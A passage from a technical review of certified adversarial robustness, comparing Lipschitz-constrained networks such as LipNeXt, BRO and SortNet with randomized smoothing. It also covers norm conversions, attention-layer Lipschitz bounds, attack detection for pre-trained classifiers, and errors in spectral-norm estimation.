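Independent checks are rare. For *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) retrained Cayley and SOC networks to compare them with CPL, but copied the published results of an improved SOC version whose code was not yet available. Nobody outside the LipNeXt team appears to have retrained LipNeXt by October 2026, and no later 1-Lipschitz network seems to have reported higher figures.

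Accuracies are lower on harder datasets but follow the same trend. On CIFAR-100, using only the standard training images, the 21-million-parameter Cayley network had a clean accuracy of 43.3% and a CRA of 29.2% at 36/255, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.4% and 44.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a LipNeXt of the same size reached 45.5% and 35.0%, again without generated images.

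### Layer type and loss

Most of BRO's 9.2-point lead over Cayley at the smallest radius in the table above comes from something other than the layer type. The two networks also differ in size, overall design and training. When Lai and colleagues gave the seven older layer types similar sizes and the same generated images, Cayley reached 77.7% and BRO 78.3%, both with 68 million parameters. The seven types differed by at most 2.3 points at any of the three radii.

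The loss can matter far more. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different losses. One loss gave a clean accuracy of 93.2%, and another gave a CRA of 61.7% at 36/255. The clean accuracy is comparable to that of a conventional convolutional network, which suggests that the special layers do not prevent good accuracy on new images. But the two figures come from separately trained networks, and Prach and Lampert could not obtain both from one.

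### Network size and generated images

A larger network does not always have higher CRA. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CRA on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that CRA fell further as the network grew, although clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the large margins a network learns on training images do not carry over to new ones.

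To address this, they added images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
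| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For a network of fixed size, the generated images add 6 to 8 points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius and about 12 at the largest. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters adds 2.5 points at the smallest radius and less than one at the others. With generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt is only 0.4 points ahead of BRO at 108/255, although it has almost four times as many parameters.

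On CIFAR-100, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images has a clean accuracy of 63.6% and a CRA of 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% at the three radii. Networks with the older layer types, which have 59 to 83 million parameters and use the same generated images, reach a CRA of at most 49.1%, 37.8% and 27.8%. The larger network's advantage is again mainly at the smallest radius.

### Why more data helps

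Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of CRA at 36/255. At that rate, the 7.7 points that BRO gained from generated images correspond to about one and a half doublings of the real data. The rate cannot hold indefinitely, because CRA cannot exceed 100%, and on the easier MNIST digits CRA had already levelled off. Adding computation without adding data helped much less.

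Prach and Lampert also found that the networks had enough capacity to fit their training data. After 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of nearly 100% on its training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on the test images. This reverses their view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seemed harder for such networks than generalising. Hu and colleagues still describe 1-Lipschitz networks as often underfitting CIFAR-100. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take a great many passes.

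To show how robustness can require more data than accuracy, Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one very small coordinate. The sign of the small coordinate always gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. But a tiny perturbation can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier has to use the large coordinates instead, which determine the label through an arbitrary table with one entry for each combination of their signs.

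With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest the classifier does no better than chance. Its expected robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.6%, although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in image space by how much the training images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left about 2% of the total variance, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. With only the top 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, its accuracy was about 43%. When they combined the top 16 with everything beyond the first 512, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified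 robust accuracy of just 35%. Much of the information that ordinary networks use is therefore in variations too small for a robust classifier to rely on.

### ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii in the next table. During training they aimed for a radius up to 1.5 times the test radius. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and CRA second, and a dash means they list no result.

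| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRO | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRO | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

No network achieves both 57.0% accuracy and 22.4% CRA at radius 1. Preparing the 2-billion-parameter network for the larger radius lowers its clean accuracy by 16 points.

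Training with generated images raised BRO's CRA at 36/255 by 3.1 points, slightly above that of a LipNeXt trained without them that has about twelve times as many parameters. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRO with generated images by only 0.5 points in CRA, but by 4.7 points in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated images, so it is unclear how much combining the two would improve accuracy.

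Larger networks do better on ImageNet, but size had a mixed effect on CIFAR-10. On a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels (about 64 million to a billion parameters) raised CRA at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, and stayed just below 27% with 64 and 128. These percentages are higher than those in the table partly because choosing among 400 classes is easier than among 1,000.

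### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading certified defences for the l2 norm. Smoothing works with any classifier. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and predicts the most common class.

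The certificate comes from a Lipschitz bound that the noise creates. Fix a class, and let h(x) be 1 if the original classifier assigns x to it and 0 otherwise. The probability of a vote for this class is

p(x) = E[h(x + σZ)],

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal values. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function, so that Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, however steep or irregular the original classifier is.

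To prove this, move x in the direction of a unit vector u. Moving the input has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise, and differentiating the normal density shows that p changes at the rate

(1/σ) · E[h(x + σZ) · (u·Z)].

For a given value of p, this rate is highest when h equals 1 exactly where u·Z exceeds some threshold t. Since u·Z is standard normal, it exceeds t with probability p when t = −Φ⁻¹(p). The expectation is then the integral of zφ(z) from t to infinity, which is φ(t) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The same argument with −u bounds the rate of decrease, so p changes no faster than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(p) changes no faster than 1/σ.

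If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the difference between their transformed scores is 2/σ-Lipschitz. The usual margin certificate then gives the radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the one that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, the radius is about 1.03.

### What smoothing costs

The probabilities have no usable formula for a deep network, so a program has to estimate them from a sample of votes. Suppose all n votes, one for each noisy copy, are for the same class. If p_A were below α^(1/n), this would happen with probability below α. The program can therefore use α^(1/n) as a lower bound on p_A, with a failure probability of at most α. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, the largest radius it can certify is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this limit for α = 0.001.

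| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a radius of 1 with 100 votes requires a σ of at least 0.67, which is very large for pixel values between 0 and 1. With 10,000 votes, a σ of 0.31 is enough, and the noisy images are easier to classify.

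According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes (evaluations of the network) per image, with a failure probability of up to 0.1%. Most researchers therefore test it on at most 1,000 images. LipNeXt achieves a CRA of 22.4% at radius 1 with one pass per image and no failure probability, provided that the program computes the bound correctly. But Hu and colleagues compare it on ImageNet only with other Lipschitz networks, so their table does not show that it certifies as many images as smoothing does at the same radius.

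Much recent progress in smoothing comes from removing the noise before classification. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy in a single step and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The certificate remains valid because the proof allows any classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so it returns the original image plus σ times its estimation error. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. They retrain the classifier on noise chosen to confuse it, and claim the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

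Other methods try to reduce the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a locally linear approximation of the network to track how noise affects the output, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Its comparison includes l1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes and cannot be compared directly with l2 results.

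### A direct comparison on segmentation

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of certificate on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They measured certified pixel accuracy, a lower bound on the share of pixels that the network still classifies correctly under any perturbation of a given size.

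The Lipschitz certificate for segmentation first computes a radius for each pixel, which is zero if the pixel is already misclassified. If the whole output is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, the squared norm of a perturbation that changes several pixels must be at least the sum of their squared radii. The certificate therefore sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and counts how many squared radii it can add before the sum exceeds ε², where ε is the largest perturbation norm allowed. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, for example, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could change at most 100 of the roughly one million pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

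The first test used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify, the smoothing method, on an unconstrained network of similar design trained on noisy images. They set SegCertify's failure probability to 0.001 and tested it on only 100 images because smoothing is slow.

| Radius | Method | Forward passes | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
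| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

Smoothing certifies more pixels once it has enough samples, but takes about 600 times as long. Doubling the forward passes from 60 to 120 adds only three seconds, so most of the time goes to other work, including the statistical tests for every pixel.

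Smoothing's higher accuracy could come from a tighter certificate or from a more accurate underlying network. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, on 128 by 128 pixel images of pets, with a radius of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz bound and was about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that smoothing's advantage with 80 or 120 samples on Cityscapes came largely from the unconstrained network, although the two tests also differ in their images and failure probabilities.

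A fast certificate can still be too weak for its purpose. In a third test, a Lipschitz network marked polyps in images from inside the bowel, taking about 0.05 seconds per image. The certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1, and at most 87% at 0.3. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz networks do not match the best smoothed segmentation networks, which use many samples or diffusion models.

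### Adversarial training

According to Brau and colleagues, the current record for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 74% empirical robust accuracy, set in 2024 by Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained their network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many.

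LipNeXt's CRA of 81.7% cannot be compared directly with the 74% reported by Bartoldson and colleagues, who, as Prach and Lampert note, measured robustness in the l-infinity norm. The usual l-infinity limit of 8 grey levels allows perturbations about twelve times as long in the l2 norm as the 36/255 at which LipNeXt reaches its figure. But it rules out some that the l2 limit allows, such as a large change to a single value, so neither test covers every perturbation in the other.

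The two percentages also bound true robust accuracy from opposite sides, with CRA as the lower bound and empirical robust accuracy as the upper bound. Even in the same norm and at the same radius, they establish which of two networks is more robust only if one network's CRA exceeds the other's empirical robust accuracy. For example, if one network has a CRA of 60% and the other has an empirical robust accuracy of 70%, either could be more robust.

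## Perturbations and models that the certificate does not cover well

A certificate in the l2 norm covers only changes to an image whose total size is within the certified radius. To cover a change of 8 grey levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, that radius would have to be about 1.74, four times the largest standard radius. Rotations, stickers and reworded sentences fall outside any small l2 ball. The method also works poorly for some models, especially transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

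### Converting between norms

For an input with d values,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞.

For an input with d values, an l2 certificate of radius r gives an l-infinity certificate of radius r/√d, and an l-infinity certificate of radius ε gives an l2 certificate of the same radius ε. Both conversions lose a lot. On CIFAR-10 images, an l2 radius of 36/255 covers less than one grey level per value, and an l-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.031, less than a quarter of 36/255. The loss grows with image size, and on a 224 by 224 image, covering 8 grey levels takes an l2 radius of about 12.

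Enlarging the l2 ball until it contains the l-infinity ball also requires robustness to perturbations outside the l-infinity ball. For example, an l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains images in which three values have changed from 0 to 1, since √3 is about 1.73.

The data would allow much larger radii. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) measured the distance from each image to the nearest one of another class. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it is at least 4.58 in the l2 norm and 0.392 in the l-infinity norm. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known image could certify half these distances on the same images, or 2.29 in l2 and 50 grey levels in l-infinity. Huster et al. acknowledge that such a classifier would probably do badly on new images, but the distances suggest that the networks, rather than the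 data, limit the certified radii.

### Why l-infinity networks are hard to build

In the l-infinity norm, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is the largest row sum of absolute values. Orthogonal matrices, which most l2 networks rely on, can have a constant above 1 in this norm. For example, a 45-degree rotation in the plane has row sums of about 1.41, and scaling the matrix to bring the constant down to 1 makes it shrink some vectors. The only square matrices that preserve the l-infinity length of every vector are those that reorder its entries and change their signs, so they cannot combine entries.

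Huster and colleagues worked out how this limits a ReLU network whose certificate multiplies the layers' constants. They consider the network's score along a straight line on which the l-infinity distance grows at a rate of 1. They prove that the sizes of all the changes in the score's slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends, add up to at most 2k, where k is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear function the slope never changes, so this sum is twice the absolute slope. A ReLU cannot increase the sum, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most its own constant.

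For |x| the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the sum is 4 and k is at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a sum of 20, which makes k at least 10. Its true constant is still 1, so its certified radii would be at least ten times too small. (The paper extends the limit to l2 by claiming that a spectral norm never exceeds the largest row sum. The matrix with a single column (1, 1) is a counterexample, with row sums of 1 and a spectral norm of √2.)

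Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits and penalised the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but then only lowered accuracy on both the training and test images. Adding layers hardly helped. An earlier method gives a tighter bound by treating two layers together and taking the worst case over all combinations of active hidden units. It gives the correct constant of 1 for |x|, but is still loose when two units can never be active at the same time.

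*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, the 2022 paper on l-infinity certificates, proves limits for any activation that acts on each value separately, not only ReLU. A small example illustrates these limits with a list of d zeros, labelled negative, and the d lists that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, all labelled positive. The function max(x_1, …, x_d) − 1/2 is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm and certifies a radius of 1/2 at every one of these inputs.

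Now take a network whose row sums are at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz. Write e_i for the list with its 1 in position i. Going from the zero list to e_i changes a first-layer unit by its i-th weight, so the absolute changes over all i add up to at most 1. The activation cannot enlarge any of them. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such units, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its changes also total at most 1. Repeating the step gives, for the final score f,

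|f(e_1) − f(0)| + … + |f(e_d) − f(0)| ≤ 1.

At least one of these differences is no larger than 1/d. If the network classifies both inputs correctly, the two scores have opposite signs, so their certified radii add up to at most 1/d and the smaller is at most 1/(2d). This limit is 1/4 for two values, instead of the possible 1/2, and about 0.00016 for 3,072 values.

### Networks built on the largest value

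Sorting escapes this limit because it compares values with one another, and so does taking a maximum. l-infinity-distance networks replace the usual weighted sum with units that compute

max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

By the triangle inequality, such a unit is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm whatever its weights are, so it needs no matrix normalisation. A single unit with all weights at 0 and b = −1/2 solves the example above with the best possible radius. But learning is slow and uneven, because for any one input the gradient reaches only the weight that attains the maximum.

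*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* generalises these units in a network called SortNet. Each SortNet unit adds an offset to every input value, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum, where the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value recovers the distance unit, and spreading the weight lets more values contribute to learning. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets and l-infinity radii.

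### Rotations, patches and edited text

Some harmless changes are large in every l-p norm. Moving a white square, 8 pixels wide, one pixel sideways on a black CIFAR-sized image turns eight pixels white and eight black, which changes 48 values by 1. The l2 norm of this change is 6.9, about 49 times the smallest standard radius, and the l-infinity norm is 1, the maximum. Small rotations have the same effect along every sharp edge. An attacker who can only shift or rotate the image chooses only a few numbers, so a certificate for such attacks should bound the score in terms of those numbers, not the pixel values.

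A patch attack replaces everything in a small region of an image, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign. Zhang and colleagues count stickers among the threats that the l2 norm covers, but the budgets they test are too small to support this. Turning one black pixel white has an l2 norm of 1.73, and their largest budget on ImageNet is 1. Defences against patches therefore use their own certificates. CrossCert, a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues cite, guarantees detection by cross-checking.

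For text, the natural measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for edit distance that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2025. It uses an extended version of the distance, with respect to which each layer of a text classifier has a known Lipschitz constant. One forward pass then gives a radius in edits. Edits come in whole numbers, so a calculated radius of 1.7 protects against one edit.

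The certificate still does not cover rewording. Turning "the film was not good" into "I disliked the film" takes five whole-word edits and keeps much the same meaning, whereas deleting "not" takes one edit and reverses it.

### When the answer ought to change

Deleting "not" is an example of the opposite danger. A classifier that certifies a radius of one edit around that sentence must give the same answer with and without the word. The certificate is valid, but the classifier is wrong about one of the two sentences. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2020 that defences against small perturbations can make such errors more common, because they train a model to ignore changes that matter.

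Images have the same problem once the radius is large enough. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and painting eight black pixels white closes the loops of a handwritten 3 and makes it an 8. The l2 norm of the change is √8, or about 2.8, so a classifier with a certified radius of 3 at the original must also classify the new image as a 3. In the l-infinity norm, a radius above 0.5 is never justified, because changes of at most 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

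Distances within a dataset do not rule this out. According to Huster and colleagues, 95% of MNIST digits are at least 4.06 from the nearest digit of another class, which seems to permit a radius of 2.03. But the space between two digits in the dataset contains other legible digits that are missing from it, so the large radius would appear successful in a test on the dataset alone.

The standard CIFAR-10 radii are probably too small for this to matter, since even 0.424 is far less than the l2 distance from changing one pixel completely. It becomes a problem if someone enlarges the ball to cover other threats. A radius of 6.9 would cover the shifted square, but about 5% of CIFAR-10 images have a neighbour of another class within 4.58, so no single l2 radius can both cover such shifts and respect the labels.

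### Local Lipschitz bounds

A global constant has to hold in the steepest part of the input space, so a steep region far away reduces the certified radius everywhere. Consider the score

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 1.8 · ReLU(x − 1).

The score f(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 1.8 ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0.2 below x = 1 and slope 2 above it. At x = 0 the score is 0.1, so the global Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a radius of 0.05, but the decision boundary is at x = −0.5, ten times as far away. Within a distance of 1 from the input, the ReLU stays off and the Lipschitz constant is 0.2, which gives the exact radius of 0.5.

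A local Lipschitz constant holds only within a region around the input, so the certified radius is the smaller of the region's radius and the score divided by the local constant. Enlarging the region may also increase the constant, which lowers the second value. Finding the best certified radius therefore requires trying several regions for each input, whereas a global constant needs computing only once.

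Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on a 2019 method called LipSDP. Suppose that the slope of an activation lies between α and β. Between two inputs, let Δv be the change in a unit's value before the activation and Δφ the change after it. Then

(Δφ − αΔv)(Δφ − βΔv) ≤ 0.

LipSDP gives each unit a weight λ ≥ 0 and looks for the largest F for which

‖Δx‖² + Σ λ(Δφ − αΔv)(Δφ − βΔv) − F‖Δy‖²

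is positive for all non-zero changes, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. In the actual network, the sum in the middle is never positive, so ‖Δy‖ is at most ‖Δx‖/√F and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√F. This takes account of how the layers fit together, which the product of their constants ignores. For |x|, it finds the true constant of 1.

For a ReLU whose input can be anything, the minimum slope α is 0 and the maximum slope β is 1. Xu and Sivaranjani first bound the input to each unit over a ball around the network's input. If the unit's input stays positive throughout the ball, both slopes are 1. If it stays negative, both are 0. Only units whose input could have either sign keep the full range, so the bound on the network's slope gets tighter. Solving for all layers at once takes a great deal of computation in deep networks. Their method solves one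 small problem per layer and passes a matrix to the next, so the computation grows in proportion to the depth. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula but is somewhat less accurate. They find that as the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the slope of the network at the ball's centre, the smallest value it could have.

How much of the gain comes from local analysis depends on the network. In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, most of the loss came from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, so a better global bound would have recovered most of it. In a network of orthogonal layers, the global bound is already much tighter, and any further gain from local analysis requires giving up the single-pass certificate.

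### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, split their input into pieces called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the layer's slope grows with the magnitude of the token values.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, a and −a, and let the weight of token x_j in the first token's average be proportional to exp(x_1 · x_j). All three weights start at 1/3 and the average is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a small value h, the weight of a rises and that of −a falls, and the average becomes approximately

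(1 + 2a²) · h/3.

The slope is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and no finite constant bounds it for every a.

If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists. Luo and colleagues list several upper bounds for it. One, by Castin and colleagues (2024), covers n tokens whose joint l2 norm is at most R:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n).

Here W_V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and A combines the matrices that determine the weights. With 100 tokens and R and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 39. An earlier bound in the same review gives 20,200 under comparable assumptions. Even 39 is far too large for a deep network, because if it applied to each of twelve attention layers, the product of the bounds would exceed 10^19. A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues also uses the attention weights at the input. It gets smaller when one token receives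 nearly all the weight, because small changes in the scores then hardly affect the average.

Other researchers have changed the attention layer. According to Brau and colleagues, replacing the product of two tokens with minus their squared distance makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence grows. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between tokens. LipsFormer also has to replace layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. This step turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1). Swapping the two values moves the input by 0.0028 and the output by 2.8, a thousand times as far, and closer values would make the ratio larger.

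As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They see modified attention mainly as a way to stabilise training. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because its Lipschitz bound comes from the noise and does not depend on the network being smoothed.

### Detecting attacks on pre-trained classifiers

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed to leave an existing classifier unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. Their starting point is a valid inequality. Let q be the margin of the predicted class, and suppose that a perturbation δ changes the prediction from class y at x to class k at x + δ. The difference f_y − f_k is at least q(x) before the change and at most −q(x + δ) after it. If the whole score vector is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, this difference can fall by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, so

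q(x) + q(x + δ) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

A successful attack therefore ends up with a small margin. The defender does not know the clean image x, so Zhang and colleagues set the margin of x to zero and reject every input whose margin is below √2 · L · ε. This is the same as rejecting every input with a certified radius below ε, which GloRo's abstaining class already did. If an input is a successful attack, a point with a different label lies within ε of it, so its certified radius cannot exceed ε.

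The rule also rejects many clean inputs. On a SortNet trained for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.5, it rejected 58.5% of clean images, while a rule based on SortNet's own certified radii rejected 86%. The two rules have the same form, so the difference must come from their constants. The new rule divides the margin by √2, but SortNet's design only makes each score 1-Lipschitz by itself, which justifies dividing by 2. The lower rejection rate may therefore result from a constant that is too small, even though the detector detected every attack in the test.

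The guarantee also does not cover attacks that only aim to have an input refused. A clean image is safe from these attacks if its certified radius is at least 2ε, because a perturbation of size ε can reduce the radius by at most ε.

Pre-trained classifiers have no useful global bound, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the constant for each input. Their basic detector attacks the input z itself, with up to ten gradient steps inside a ball of radius ε, and ends at a point z′. It then estimates

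L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε),

where both margins refer to the class predicted at z, so q(z′) is negative if the prediction has changed. The detector rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The estimated constant cancels out. The detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack succeeds, or ends on the boundary. (This simplification is this reference's own calculation.) A second detector, which also climbs to a nearby point with a larger margin, rejects all of these inputs and sometimes a few more.

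This test is sensible because the ball around a successful adversarial image always contains the clean image, but the test depends on how well ten gradient steps search that ball. The table gives percentages for the basic detector against a standard gradient attack.

| Classifier | ε | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected | Attacks called certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100 | 29.5 | 76.4 |
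| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5 | 9.0 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 99.6 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 97.4 | 2.8 | 35.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.5 | 97.0 | 14.0 | 39.8 |

ViT-B/16, a transformer, rejects the fewest clean images. Adversarial training also cut the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the second detector rejected at ε = 0.5, from 93.6% to 32.2%. On ImageNet, the two detectors ran about 20 and 9 times as fast as randomized smoothing with 512 noisy copies.

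In the last column, an attack counts as certified if L′ is at least as large as the constant that the inequality requires for that pair of clean and altered images. If the attack used its whole budget, z′ must lie on the far side of the boundary by at least the clean image's margin. Checking this requires the clean image. The percentage describes only attacks that the researchers generated and, unlike a certificate in the usual sense, gives no guarantee about other attacks.

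The detector's performance also changes with the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried one that maximises the margin of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the basic detector rejected every successful attack, but the share called certified fell from 76.4% to 9.0%. On ImageNet at the same ε, the detector caught only 87.4% of the successful attacks. Estimating the constant from several probes raised the certified shares above 89% in both cases, but made the detector slower and more likely to reject clean inputs. None of these attacks targeted the detector's own search, for example by looking for altered images from which ten gradient steps fail to find the boundary.

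The detectors also do badly in the l-infinity norm. On the same VGG16 network, the second detector rejected 80% of clean images at a radius of 1.5 grey levels and 90.5% at 2.

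## When the reported certificate is wrong

A certified radius is valid only if the program that computes it uses a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and some programs do not. They may estimate the constant from below, use a factor that is correct only on average, or lose accuracy to rounding, and any of these can make the reported radius too large. In one demonstration, a published program certified nearly all of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified radius succeeded on most of them.

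A certifying program is sound if every radius it reports is valid. The radius is a margin divided by a bound on the Lipschitz constant L, so overstating L lowers certified robust accuracy (CRA) but keeps the program sound, while understating L makes it unsound.

### Estimating the spectral norm from below

Many programs bound L by multiplying the layers' spectral norms, which they estimate by power iteration. The estimate measures how much a weight matrix W stretches one vector, while the spectral norm is the most that W can stretch any vector. The estimate therefore never exceeds the norm, and stopping early usually leaves it too low.

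Small errors compound over many layers. If the norm estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the product is 0.99^20 = 0.818 times what it should be, and the reported radius is 1/0.818 = 1.22 times as large as the bound justifies. An input with a reported radius of 0.15 would have a justified radius of 0.123, yet it would count towards CRA at 36/255, or 0.141. The prediction may still be stable at that distance, because the product of the norms usually exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, but the calculation does not prove it.

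Power iteration can also settle on the wrong value. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. If power iteration starts from (0, 1), the vector never changes and the estimate stays at 1. A random starting vector makes this very unlikely but does not rule it out.

Björck iteration happens to repair errors in the estimated norm of ordinary matrices. Serrurier and colleagues run 15 Björck steps after dividing by the estimate. If the estimate is at least half the true norm, no singular value exceeds 2 after the division, and a single step leaves none above 1, apart from rounding.

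### Gram iteration

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced a method that approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. That norm equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it cannot be smaller than the largest singular value.

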